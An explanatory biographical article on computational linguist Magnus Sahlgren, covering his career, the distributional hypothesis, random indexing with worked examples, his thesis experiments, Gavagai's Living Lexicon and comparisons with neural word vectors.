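# Magnus Sahlgren: from word-space models to GPT-SW3

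## Sahlgren's career in outline and the idea of meaning from word use

Magnus Sahlgren is a Swedish computational linguist who builds computer models of human language. He is known mainly for two pieces of work. Around 2001, in Stockholm, he helped develop random indexing, a way to compute word meanings from text with little computing power. About twenty years later, he led the research at AI Sweden for GPT-SW3, a family of large language models for Swedish and the other Nordic languages. ELLIIT, a Swedish research network, describes his work as combining computational linguistics, philosophy and artificial intelligence.

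The two projects share the premise that a computer can learn a good deal about what words mean from how people use them, without a dictionary or hand-written rules. In the mid-1990s this idea was close to a curiosity. Large language models now apply it on an enormous scale, and the old argument over how much a machine can learn from text alone has become a practical one.

### Posts and institutions

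Sahlgren started at the Swedish Institute of Computer Science (SICS), a research institute in Kista, on the edge of Stockholm, that later became part of RISE. The Org, a website that collects career histories, lists him as a research scientist there from 2000 to 2010. The starting date is plausible because his paper *Random Indexing of Linguistic Units for Vector-Based Semantic Analysis* reports the results of a SICS project that ended in 2001.

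Sahlgren received his doctorate in computational linguistics from Stockholm University in 2006, while he was still at SICS. In the acknowledgments of his thesis, *The Word-Space Model* (2006), he thanks his supervisor, Jussi Karlgren, and his mentor, Pentti Kanerva, whom he credits with inventing random indexing.

Sahlgren founded Gavagai, a language technology company, in 2008 and, according to The Org, was its chief scientist until 2018. He also held a temporary post at Stockholm University in 2008. The Org lists it as acting head of the computational linguistics department, while DeepAI's *Magnus Sahlgren*, another third-party profile, lists it as acting professor, and he may have been both.

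Sahlgren then worked as a senior research scientist at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). ELLIIT confirms the post, but the dates, 2017 to 2018, come only from The Org.

Sahlgren's dates at RISE (Research Institutes of Sweden) are the least certain. RISE is a state-owned group of institutes that does applied research with industry and the public sector. The Org lists him there from 2008 to 2021, which overlaps with its own entry for SICS, perhaps because it counted years at SICS as part of his time at RISE. AI Sweden (2021), announcing his next job, says he headed RISE's language processing group for five years, which would mean he started in that role around 2016. The announcement is the better guide to when he led the group, though that period still overlaps with his time at FOI. RISE's *AI in Swedish can transform the public sector* describes him, as Head of Natural Language Processing,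 leading a project to build a language model for Swedish government agencies.

On 6 December 2021, AI Sweden announced Sahlgren's appointment as Head of Research for Natural Language Understanding. AI Sweden is the national centre for applied AI and has a partner network of companies and public bodies. Sahlgren also had a music career alongside his research, and Computer Weekly's *Sweden is developing its own big language model* describes him as a "former heavy metal guitarist".

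### The distributional hypothesis

Sahlgren's work is based on the distributional hypothesis. As he states it in his thesis, words with similar distributional properties have similar meanings. A word's distributional properties describe where it appears, such as which words are beside it and which documents contain it. People seem to use this information too. Someone who keeps meeting the unfamiliar word "oud" in sentences about strings, tuning and players will soon infer that it means something similar to "lute", without having seen or heard an oud.

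Researchers usually trace the hypothesis to the American linguist Zellig Harris, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* dates his explicit statement of it to 1954. Harris wanted linguistics to deal only with what is inside language. He looked at what each element occurs with. If two elements both tend to occur with a third, the linguist may put them in the same class. Harris believed that this procedure, applied to sounds, word parts and syntactic units in turn, could classify a whole language without appealing to meaning or history.

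Harris brought meaning back in as something the procedure could measure. He expected that if A and B differ in meaning more than A and C do, the distributions of A and B would usually differ more as well: "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution." He accepted that causes outside language shape what people say, but claimed that these causes always leave a distributional trace that the linguist can work from.

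In the encyclopedia's version of the hypothesis, similar meanings produce similar distributions. A computer program has only the distributions and has to infer meaning from them, which is a weaker inference. For example, "good" and "bad" have opposite meanings but very similar distributions, since both go in front of "news", "weather" and "idea".

In *The distributional hypothesis*, a paper drawn from his thesis, Sahlgren responds to critics who complain that "semantic similarity" lumps together synonyms, opposites and words for broader and narrower categories. He argues that the broad notion is psychologically real, because people asked how similar two words are answer quickly, without needing the term explained, and largely agree with each other. This is a fair defence of modelling similarity, but it is less helpful for building a system that must not confuse "rising" with "falling". Sahlgren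 concedes that the unrefined method cannot identify which kind of similarity two words have.

The direct evidence he cites is older. In 1965 Rubenstein and Goodenough asked university students to judge how close in meaning the nouns in each of 65 pairs were, and compared the answers with how similar the nouns' contexts were. Nouns judged closer in meaning tended to appear in more similar contexts. Miller and Charles repeated the experiment in 1991 with 30 of the same pairs and got very similar results. The correlation therefore held up after a quarter of a century, though only for a small, overlapping set of nouns.

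A deeper objection is that meaning involves things in the world and ideas in people's heads, and a text contains neither. Sahlgren responds by narrowing the claim. He argues that distributional models capture the meanings "that are in the text", which are all the linguistic meanings there are if a theory defines linguistic meaning as relations between words. This is consistent, but it depends on accepting that definition. Someone who thinks that knowing the meaning of "knife" includes being able to recognise a knife will reject the definition, and no result about word counts can settle that disagreement.

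### Words as lists of numbers

To use the hypothesis, a computer has to record each word's distribution in a form it can compare with others. The standard form is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can also serve as the coordinates of a point in space. Words with similar vectors lie close together.

Psychologists had used such lists since the early 1950s, when Charles Osgood had people rate words on seven-point scales between opposites like "small" and "large" or "docile" and "dangerous". In the thesis's simplified illustration, "mouse" gets 2, 6 and 1 on three scales and "rat" gets 2, 6 and 4, so the animals differ only in how dangerous they seem. But somebody has to choose the scales, and nobody knows how many would cover a whole vocabulary. In the early 1990s, Hinrich Schütze and others instead derived the numbers from text by counting.

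Sahlgren demonstrates the counting on a famous sentence of Wittgenstein's: "Whereof one cannot speak thereof one must be silent". Let the context of a word be the word immediately before it and the word immediately after. Each word gets a row, each possible neighbour a column, and each cell records how often the two stand side by side. Four of the rows come out like this, leaving out the columns for "whereof" and "be", which hold only zeros here:

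| Word | one | cannot | speak | thereof | must | silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| thereof | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| speak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| be | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The row is the word's vector. "Cannot" and "thereof" have identical rows because both stand between "one" and "speak", so by this measure they mean the same thing. This result is absurd because nine words are far too few. The method depends on such accidents averaging out over millions of words.

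The columns can also be documents instead of words, with each cell recording how often a word occurs in a document. The arithmetic is the same, but Sahlgren argues in his thesis that the two choices pick up different relations between words.

For the comparison, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors x and y with n numbers each, it is

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (√(x₁² + … + xₙ²) × √(y₁² + … + yₙ²))

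The top line multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, so only contexts that the words share contribute. The bottom line is the product of the vectors' lengths. With plain counts, which are never negative, the result lies between 0 (no shared contexts) and 1 (the same contexts in the same proportions).

*The distributional hypothesis* gives an invented example with two words. The first occurs once in document 1, twice in document 4 and five times in document 7. The second occurs three times in document 1, once each in documents 4 and 5, and twice in document 7. Multiplying the two words' counts in each document and adding the results gives 1×3 + 2×1 + 5×2 = 15. The two vectors of counts have lengths √30 and √15, whose product is about 21.2. Dividing 15 by 21.2 gives a cosine of 0.71, which counts as fairly similar.

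Dividing by the lengths prevents common words from scoring high against almost anything just because their counts are large. For example, doubling every count in a word's row doesn't change its scores.

Another weakness of raw counts is that some contexts are uninformative, so when the columns are documents, most systems also weight the counts. A common part of the weighting, which Karen Spärck Jones introduced in 1972, is the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document gets a weight of log 1, which is zero, so its counts are ignored.

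A word's position in the space is informative only when compared with the positions of other words. Sahlgren gives the example of "massaman", whose coordinates become useful when they show that it lies nearer to "panaeng", another Thai curry, than to "norrsken", the Swedish word for the northern lights.

A table with a row and a column for each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary has 2.5 billion cells, nearly all of them zero, and it grows with each new word. Random indexing was a response to this problem of size.

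### From word vectors to language models

A language model also learns from patterns of use, but it has a different job. Sahlgren, in *Large Language Models (in Sweden, the Nordics and Europe)*, a set of lecture slides, puts it in one line: language models "learn a probability distribution over language". In practice, a model such as GPT-SW3 takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. Multiplying these together, token by token, gives the probability of a whole passage:

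P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training goes through huge amounts of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Sahlgren told Computer Weekly that this was the only training objective for the Swedish models.

An example from Sahlgren's paper shows how language models relate to the distributional hypothesis. In the phrases "to have a splendid time in Rome" and "to have a wonderful time in Rome", the words "splendid" and "wonderful" have the same neighbours, so a table of counts places them together. A language model trained on many such phrases predicts better if it treats both words as likely after "to have a" and expects much the same words after either. It therefore uses the same regularity without being programmed to build a table.

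A large language model does more with this regularity than a table of word vectors does. The table holds one fixed row per word, so every sense of "bank" ends up in the same row. The surrounding words usually show which sense a writer meant. In a 1955 experiment that Sahlgren cites, Kaplan showed people an ambiguous word with only two words on either side, and they could almost always identify the sense. A language model uses this kind of information to compute a new representation of each word from the text so far. It also uses word order, so it can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", which produce identical tables when neighbours on both sides are counted. Unlike a table of vectors, it can also generate text by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text.

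A large language model still contains something like the older word-space model. Its first layer is a table with one vector per token, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares to a distributional model and in effect calls the model's lexicon. The encyclopedia describes large language models as a generalisation of distributional semantics, with grammatical and reasoning abilities added. That description best fits the first phase of training. Sahlgren's slides list further phases, fine-tuning and sometimes alignment, in which developers train the model on chosen examples or on people's judgments of its answers. A finished chatbot has therefore learned from more than the distribution of words in ordinary text, so its abilities are not clear evidence of what a model can learn from that distribution alone.

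## The 2006 thesis and random indexing

A full table of word counts keeps growing as researchers add text, and most of its cells hold zeros because most words appear in only a few contexts, however much text there is. In the tables Sahlgren built for his thesis, more than 99% of the cells were zeros. By the late 1980s, researchers were looking for ways to compress such tables into smaller, denser ones.

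### Latent semantic analysis

The best-known technique was latent semantic analysis (LSA), which began as a way to improve document search. A plain search for "boats" misses a document that only mentions "ships". LSA reduces such misses by replacing the thousands of columns with a few hundred new ones, in which words from similar documents get similar values.

The compression uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard piece of linear algebra that rewrites a table F as a product of three matrices:

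F = U × S × Vᵀ

U has a row for each word and V has a row for each document. S holds the singular values, which measure how much each hidden dimension contributes to the table. LSA keeps the few hundred largest and drops the rest, so multiplying the matrices back together gives only an approximation of F. The loss can be useful. Suppose "boat" and "ship" never share a document, but both often share one with "harbour". Their cosine is 0 in the full table, but after the compression they tend to be close together.

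Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, presented LSA as a theory of how people learn so much from so little information. They tested it on 80 synonym questions from TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. One question asks which of "sea", "location", "latitude" and "climate" is closest in meaning to "spot". The program picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with that of "spot". Guessing would get 25% of the questions right. According to Sahlgren, LSA got 36% without SVD and 64.4% with it, and the second score is about the same as that of the average foreign applicant to an American college.

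In *An Introduction to Random Indexing*, Sahlgren objects that SVD takes a lot of memory and time on a large table. Anyone who adds text has to rebuild the table and compress it again. New documents can instead be "folded" into the old compressed space, but this relies on the old scaling and may work badly if the new text is on a different topic. SVD also can't start until the full table exists, so the original obstacle remains.

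### How random indexing works

Random indexing grew out of Pentti Kanerva's work on sparse distributed memory, a model of memory that uses long, mostly random patterns. At SICS, Kanerva and his colleagues Jan Kristoferson and Anders Holst applied such patterns to text.

Kanerva, Kristoferson and Holst (2000), in *Random Indexing of Text Samples for Latent Semantic Analysis*, start from another way of building the ordinary table. Landauer and Dumais had 30,000 text samples. Give each sample a label of 30,000 numbers, with a single 1 in the sample's own position and zeros elsewhere. Each time a word occurs in a sample, add the sample's label to the word's row. This produces exactly the usual table of counts. Random indexing follows the same procedure with much shorter labels:

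1. Each context, whether a document or a neighbouring word, gets an index vector. This is a fixed list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, with a few +1s and equally many −1s in random positions. Kanerva and his colleagues used 1,800 numbers with four of each.
2. Each word gets a context vector of the same length, which starts out as all zeros. The program reads through the text and, at every occurrence of the word, adds the index vectors of the contexts it finds there.

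A small example with eight numbers per vector shows the arithmetic. Let the index vectors of three context words be

- drink: (1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- hot: (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0)
- drive: (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0)

In a tiny text, "coffee" occurs twice with "drink" and once with "hot", "tea" occurs once with each, and "car" occurs twice with "drive".

| Word | Sum | Context vector |
|---|---|---|
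| coffee | 2 × drink + hot | (2, 1, 0, −2, 0, −1, 0, 0) |
| tea | drink + hot | (1, 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, 0) |
| car | 2 × drive | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0) |

Multiplying the vectors for "coffee" and "tea" entry by entry and adding the products gives 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6. The vectors have lengths √10 and 2, so their cosine is 6 / 6.32, or about 0.95. "Coffee" and "car" have no nonzero entries in the same position, so their cosine is 0. A plain table of counts, with the rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2), gives exactly the same cosines.

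The match is perfect only because the three index vectors don't overlap. Eight positions have room for only four such vectors, far too few for a real vocabulary. Suppose the random draw had given "drive" the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0), which shares its first position with "drink". The vector for "car" would then be (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −2, 0), and its cosine with "coffee" would rise from 0 to about 0.45, although the two words share no contexts. If the signs in the vector for "drive" were reversed, the cosine would be about −0.45.

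### Why the errors stay small

Write f(w, k) for the number of times word w occurs in context k, and i(k) for the index vector of k. The context vector of w is the sum of f(w, k) × i(k) over all contexts. Multiplying the context vectors of two words w and v therefore gives two kinds of terms:

c(w) · c(v) = Σ f(w, k) f(v, k) × [i(k) · i(k)] + Σ f(w, k) f(v, m) × [i(k) · i(m)]

The left-hand sum runs over the contexts that the words share. Each index vector multiplied by itself gives the number of its non-zero entries, so this sum is the product from the plain table times a constant, which drops out of the cosine. In the example the constant is 2, so the plain table's 3 became 6. The right-hand sum runs over pairs of different contexts, k and m, and is noise. Its terms are as likely to be negative as positive, so they largely cancel.

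The amount of noise that remains depends on the length of the vectors. The cosine of two random index vectors of length r typically differs from zero by about 1/√r, which is roughly 0.4 for vectors of length 8 but only 0.024 for length 1,800. With eight non-zero entries in 1,800 positions, about 96% of pairs have no non-zero positions in common, and a single shared position changes the cosine by only an eighth.

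Such vectors are nearly orthogonal, meaning almost at right angles to each other. A space with r dimensions has only r directions that are exactly at right angles to each other but vastly more that nearly are, so 1,800 positions can serve tens of thousands of contexts. More generally, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 guarantees that a random projection of a set of points into a smaller space roughly preserves the distances between them, provided the smaller space has enough dimensions. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. Random indexing amounts to such a projection, carried out while the program reads instead of afterwards.

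### What it gained in practice

A program can compare context vectors at any point while processing the text. A new document needs a new index vector and a new word needs a new row, but the rows never get longer. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a table with 1,800 columns has 90 million cells, compared with 2.5 billion in a full word-by-word table.

This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. If more than 99% of the full table is zero, a program that stores only the nonzero cells has fewer than 25 million to keep, plus their positions. The method's stronger advantages are that its vectors have a fixed width and that it doesn't need SVD. Sahlgren also gives the computation needed to produce the vectors as the number of words times their length, but that is the size of the finished table, and the running time also depends on the amount of text.

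On the TOEFL questions, Kanerva and colleagues scored 48–51% with documents as contexts, after a simple normalisation. That was higher than LSA's 36% without SVD, though the two used different collections of texts, and well below LSA's score with SVD. Using a few neighbouring words as contexts raised the score to 62–70%. According to Sahlgren, he and Jussi Karlgren reached 72% by first reducing inflected forms such as "drinks" and "drank" to the base form "drink".

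Sahlgren and Karlgren also used random indexing to build bilingual dictionaries from translated documents, without relying on an existing dictionary. They gave each document and its translation the same index vector, so English and German words that occurred in the same pairs of documents ended up with similar context vectors. About 60% of the translations found this way, for English–German and Swedish–Spanish, were also in online dictionaries.

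Search went less well. Sahlgren rates the results of adding similar words to a user's query from "reasonably good" to "downright catastrophic". He mostly blames poor text preparation and badly tuned search engines, but he also suspected a deeper problem, that nobody knew what kind of similarity the vectors captured.

### The question of the thesis

*The Word-Space Model* examines what kind of meaning a word space captures. Researchers had tuned their models for one application after another without settling this question. Sahlgren (2006) calls the field's evaluation methods "infantile" in *Towards pertinent evaluation methodologies for word-space models*.

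Sahlgren draws his answer from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its place in a language from how it differs from other words. French "mouton" covers both the animal and its meat, while English uses "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat. So "mouton" and "sheep" can refer to the same animal but have different places in their languages.

Words that occur together, such as "drink" and "coffee", have a syntagmatic relation, while words that can replace each other, such as "coffee" and "tea", have a paradigmatic relation. Sahlgren proposes that the choice of context decides which relation dominates the word space. If the contexts are text regions, such as documents or sentences, words that occur in the same regions get similar vectors, so the space should be mainly syntagmatic. If the contexts are neighbouring words, words with similar neighbours get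 similar vectors even if they never occur together, so the space should be mainly paradigmatic.

### The experiments

Sahlgren used two collections of English texts. The main one was TASA, about 10.8 million words of high-school reading on subjects from health to business. It is divided into sections of about 150 words, so he could compare using whole sections as regions with using single sentences. He used the British National Corpus, about 107 million words, only for the synonym questions. For the neighbouring words, he tried windows of one to ten words on each side, and up to twenty when he compared the spaces directly with each other.

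None of these spaces used random indexing. Sahlgren kept the full-length vectors, with up to 784,819 numbers each for TASA, so that compression wouldn't affect the comparison. This was probably wise, because the average cosine between nearest neighbours in the sentence-based space was only 0.08. Random indexing with 1,800 dimensions has a typical chance error of 0.024, and among thousands of candidate words some errors would be several times larger, enough to replace real neighbours with accidental ones.

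The region-based and window-based spaces differed greatly. For each of 13,383 words, Sahlgren compared the ten nearest neighbours in a region-based space with the ten nearest in a window-based one. The lists shared under 2% of their words when the window covered one word on each side, and about 10% when it covered twenty. The two region-based spaces, one made from sections and the other from sentences, shared 37%. For "knife", the section-based space returned "cut", "blade", "spoon" and "cutterhead", along with "Noni" and "Nimuk", a boy and his dog in a story about a knife. The window-based space returned "spoon", "pencil", "blanket", "hammer", "shovel" and "hat".

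He then ran five tests against outside material:

- **Thesaurus:** how many of a word's nearest neighbours are in its entry in the Moby thesaurus.
- **Associations:** how many are among the first words that people thought of in a study with more than 6,000 participants.
- **Synonyms:** the 80 TOEFL questions.
- **Antonyms:** whether a word's nearest neighbour is its opposite, for 38 pairs such as "deep" and "shallow".
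- **Part of speech:** how many of the ten nearest neighbours belong to the same word class, such as noun or verb.

The best scores, on the stricter of his two measures where there were two, were:

| Test | Text regions | Neighbouring words |
|---|---|---|
| Thesaurus | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| Associations | 15.4% | 8.8% |
| Synonyms | 67.5% | 75% |
| Antonyms | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Part of speech | 53.4% | 72.9% |

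The part-of-speech result is the clearest. Words that can replace each other are usually the same part of speech, and the window-based space with the narrowest window did best by almost 20 points. The window-based approach also did better on the synonym test, but by only six questions out of 80. The gap is larger when both approaches use the TASA corpus, where the region-based space got 60%. It needed the bigger British corpus to reach 67.5%. However, Sahlgren chose the cut-off for very common words in the window-based spaces by trying values on these same synonym questions, which probably helped them a little.

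The thesaurus and antonym tests give little basis for choosing between the window-based and region-based spaces. When Sahlgren counted only the nearest neighbour, the window-based space overtook the region-based one on the thesaurus test, 34% to 30%. On the looser antonym measure, which accepts the opposite anywhere among the ten nearest neighbours, the window-based space found 20 of the 38 pairs and the region-based one found 18.

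The syntagmatic side of the argument relies mostly on the association test, which is weak evidence for it. When given "demon", 55% of participants responded with "devil", which is a paradigmatic relation by Sahlgren's own account. He acknowledges that the responses mix both types, but concludes that they are mainly syntagmatic, partly because the sentence-based space matched them best. This comes close to assuming what the test was meant to establish. However, he presents the experiments as "indications" and says that his main contribution is theoretical.

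He concludes that syntagmatic and paradigmatic relations are the ends of a continuum. Smaller regions make a space more syntagmatic, and narrower windows make it more paradigmatic. Windows of two or three words on each side work best for synonyms. Someone building a system can therefore choose which relation to model by choosing the context.

The distinction also suggests why SVD helped LSA so much. LSA counts words in documents, which gives syntagmatic vectors, while synonyms are paradigmatic. SVD recovers some of the paradigmatic relation by giving similar vectors to words that occur with the same other words. Sahlgren calls the result "poor man's" paradigmatic relations. He infers that SVD is unnecessary when the contexts are neighbouring words, but Reinhard Rapp, whose result he cites, got 69% on the TOEFL questions with such contexts and 92.5% after adding SVD. So SVD must do more than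 turn one relation into the other. Random indexing can't offer the same improvement, because it is designed to reproduce the similarities of the original table, including their faults. Kanerva and colleagues had pointed out that one could still run SVD on the smaller table.

### Adding word order

Standard random indexing ignores the order of the words inside a window. In *Permutations as a Means to Encode Order in Word Space* (2008), Sahlgren, Holst and Kanerva proposed a way to encode that order. Before adding a neighbour's index vector, their method rearranges the vector's numbers in a fixed way that depends on the neighbour's position.

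The simplest rearrangement is a shift. Suppose "dog" has the index vector (1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0). When "dog" comes just before the focus word, every number moves one place to the left and the first number moves to the end, giving (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). When "dog" comes just after, every number moves one place to the right and the last number moves to the front, giving (0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0). The nonzero numbers fall in different places, so "dog" before "bites" and "dog" after "bites" count as different contexts. A plain table would need an extra set of columns for every position, whereas the shifted vectors keep their length. Reversing the shift on a word's context vector and comparing the result with the index vectors shows which words tend to appear in that position.

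A program can use one rearrangement for all words to the left and another for all words to the right, or a separate one for each exact position. According to Sahlgren's summary of the results, marking left and right improved the paradigmatic vectors, but marking exact position did not. This is probably because exact positions divide the evidence among too many contexts. In "a splendid time" and "a really splendid time", "a" is at different distances from "splendid", so the program treats the same word as two unrelated contexts.

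Researchers still used the idea after random indexing's popularity had peaked. In *Bringing Order to Neural Word Embeddings with Embeddings Augmented by Random Permutations* (2018), Cohen and Widdows applied permutations while training neural word vectors and improved accuracy by 8% on a difficult set of analogy questions.

### One vector per word

Permutations don't help with words that have several senses, because all the senses are still added into a single vector. When the senses are unrelated, that vector may represent none of them well. Sahlgren calls this one of the method's most serious weaknesses. He suspected that it affected the synonym test, where the British corpus gave the best results when he ignored all words with more than 8,000 occurrences. For TASA, a tenth of the size, the best limit was around 15,000. He reasoned that a collection with more varied topics mixes more senses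 into its common words. He ends the thesis by advising readers to ask anyone who claims to model human understanding "how many senses does your model have?"

Researchers usually represented a sentence or document by adding up the vectors of its words, which blends them into an average. Sahlgren is surprised that this ever works. He also assumes a language with fairly regular word order and doubts that the approach suits languages with free word order.

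In the thesis, Sahlgren's answer to whether the vectors hold meaning depends on how meaning is defined. He says a word space is a complete model of meaning if meaning consists of syntagmatic and paradigmatic relations, but "the answer will be very different" if meaning is essentially reference to things in the world. Even under the first definition, the claim covers only single words, since he also says that a complete model should handle phrases and whole texts.

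In the thesis, Sahlgren accepted that a word space may correctly place "guitar" near "bass" and "lute" and still be unable to pick out a guitar in a room. He added that Saussure and Harris themselves would have insisted that human concepts involve more than relations between words. He thought a model could in principle take in context from outside language, but only after "a radical innovation" in how researchers define and use context. He took a harder line in his 2008 paper on the distributional hypothesis, where he dismissed as "irrelevant" the criticism that patterns in text are not enough for full meaning.

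## Gavagai, RISE and the defence of language models

In 2008 Sahlgren and Jussi Karlgren, who had supervised his thesis, founded Gavagai to sell software based on their research. The company was a spin-off from SICS, where both men had worked.

### What the company sold

Gavagai's first product, Ethersource, monitored news and social media as they appeared to detect changes in what people were writing about. LT-Innovate (2012), a language-technology industry group, dates its first commercial use to May 2011. Customers used it to assess security threats and to track market sentiment about tradable assets and consumer sentiment about brands. Business was still at an early stage two years later, when *New Issue Oversubscribed* (2013), a Gavagai press release about a share issue, described a number of commercial projects as pilots. The release also claims, without giving figures, that the technology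 "outperforms other technologies on important performance measures".

According to KTH's *Gavagai, a company founded by Jussi Karlgren, in the news* (2014), the company's data could help predict sales and election results. Karlgren told Swedish television that the company didn't need to snoop, because its system could read everything that was public. This addresses the privacy concern, but election predictions could still be inaccurate because many voters never post anything.

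The company's name comes from a thought experiment in W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "momentary slice of a rabbit's life". Pointing at more rabbits won't help, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) summarises Quine's argument that there is no fact about which translation is right, because the choice barely affects which sentences are true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *Gavagai and TZQQA* (2017), Quine also held that there is nothing in meaning beyond what people can observe in behaviour. The name suits a company that looked for meaning in usage, although Quine's linguist could see the rabbit as well as hear the word.

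In 2017 the company joined KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, in a project to interpret dolphin sounds, a problem much like Quine's. "We don't know what they are talking about yet", Karlgren said in an interview quoted in the World Economic Forum's *A dolphin dictionary* (2017).

Sahlgren was Gavagai's chief scientist until 2018. The company's later product, Gavagai Explorer, analysed customers' comments in 47 languages. The product is no longer sold and the company closed in 2024, according to *Gavagai (discontinued)* on the software-review site TrustRadius.

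### The Living Lexicon

The fullest public account of Gavagai's technology concerns the Living Lexicon, an online thesaurus that a program compiled without human editors. *The Gavagai Living Lexicon* (Sahlgren, 2015) announced the thesaurus, which then covered 14 languages. Its English vocabulary had over 2.5 million terms, of which the 200,000 most common had entries. Each entry listed words that people used in similar ways to the term, words that appeared in the same documents, and common phrases.

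*The Gavagai Living Lexicon*, a conference paper by Sahlgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, reports that the lexicon covered 20 languages by March 2016. The program processed news, blogs and forums, taking in about 20 million documents a day at peak times, or more than a billion words. Random indexing suits such a stream, but simply adding vectors together causes problems that researchers normally fix using the full table of counts, which random indexing never builds.

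The biggest problem is very frequent words. "The" stands next to almost everything, so its index vector ends up in almost every context vector. A common remedy is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. It needs a separate count for every pair of words, and random indexing has already mixed those counts together. Sahlgren and his colleagues instead multiplied each context word's index vector by a weight before adding it:

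w(b) = e^(−λ × f(b) / V)

Here f(b) is the number of times the context word b has occurred so far, V is the number of different words so far, and λ is a constant that the developers choose. With λ = 10 and a million different words, a word with 1,000 occurrences gets a weight of 0.99 and one with 500,000 gets 0.007. In a stream that never ends, new words turn up more and more rarely, so V grows more slowly than the counts, and even ordinary words would eventually get weights near zero. Someone would have to lower λ or reset the counts now and then.

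Adding also pulls all the context vectors towards one shared direction. The program estimates this direction by summing all the vectors, then subtracts from each vector the part that lies along the shared direction. If the shared direction is (1, 1) and a word's vector is (3, 1), the program subtracts (2, 2), leaving (1, −1).

Fixed phrases distort the vectors too. "White" occurs so often in "white house" that its neighbours may include "brick" and "beach", which also go with "house". Such a phrase leaves a few very high numbers in the vector. The program looks for vectors in which fewer than 1% of the numbers exceed half the highest one, then searches for the index vector that best matches the peaks. Because the program encodes word order by shifting index vectors, the match also shows whether "house" came before or after "white". The program then adds "white house" to the vocabulary as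 a separate term and removes most of the phrase's effect on "white".

Quality control was harder, because the lexicon changed daily and there was no correct version to compare it with. Automatic tests ran whenever the developers changed the software, but they covered only the lists of similar words. Sahlgren and colleagues wanted as little human involvement as possible, but admitted that human ratings might be the most relevant check. They pointed out that a model can score well on standard tests and still return irrelevant neighbours.

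They compared the method with word2vec, a small neural network that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google had released in 2013. Word2vec learns by prediction. Its CBOW version predicts a word from its neighbours, and its skip-gram version predicts the neighbours from the word. Training adjusts the vectors to improve the predictions, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. All the models read the same 1.1 billion words of Wikipedia:

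| Model | Synonyms (TOEFL) | Similarity ratings (SimLex-999) | Same category (BLESS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon method, marking left and right | 88.75% | 0.33 | 77.5% |
| Lexicon method, marking exact position | 78.75% | 0.32 | 79% |
| CBOW | 85% | 0.35 | 84.5% |
| Skip-gram | 81.25% | 0.34 | 80.5% |
| PMI | 81.25% | 0.38 | 69.3% |

The lexicon method beat CBOW on synonyms by three questions out of 80. The paper's text ranks the lexicon method second on BLESS, but its table shows skip-gram ahead of it. Still, a method from 2000, with some careful fixes, performed about as well as the neural networks that were replacing it.

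The repairs did not solve the problem of words with several senses. The lexicon sorted a word's neighbours into groups, and Sahlgren's announcement says that it had learned both the clothing and the legal sense of "suit". But each word still had a single vector. In the Wikipedia test, the five nearest neighbours of "suit" were "suits", "lawsuit", "countersuit", "complaint" and "counterclaim", with no clothing among them, so grouping these neighbours could not recover the clothing sense.

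### Older and neural word vectors compared

Every model in that comparison had plenty of text. In *The Effects of Data Size and Frequency Range on Distributional Semantic Models* (2016), Sahlgren and Alessandro Lenci, a linguist at the University of Pisa, asked which model to choose when text is scarce or the words are rare.

They took the first 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of ukWaC, a collection of British web pages, and trained seven models on each portion. All the models used the two words on either side of each word as context. Two of the seven applied SVD to PMI-weighted counts. One kept the 200 strongest dimensions, as LSA does. The other, "inverted" SVD, threw those 200 away and kept the next 2,800.

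Each model took two synonym tests and three tests of agreement with human ratings. Averaging the five published scores, with correlations multiplied by 100, gives:

| Model | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 8.5 | 16.6 | 21.5 | 27.1 |
| PMI, negative values set to zero | 14.3 | 32.2 | 43.2 | 47.6 |
| SVD, strongest dimensions kept | 14.5 | 25.6 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
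| SVD, strongest dimensions removed | 15.2 | 34.7 | 49.8 | 54.1 |
| Random indexing | 12.3 | 26.0 | 38.2 | 43.1 |
| Skip-gram | 8.1 | 28.6 | 45.7 | 55.1 |
| CBOW | 7.6 | 24.7 | 41.5 | 50.4 |

Sahlgren and Lenci conclude that neural models do worse on small data and that inverted SVD is the most reliable choice. The second conclusion is well supported, since inverted SVD has the best average at every size except the largest, where skip-gram is one point ahead. The first needs qualifying. The neural models did worst on a million words, but at that size no model beat guessing on one synonym test, and only two narrowly did on the other. At 10 million words, skip-gram was already third.

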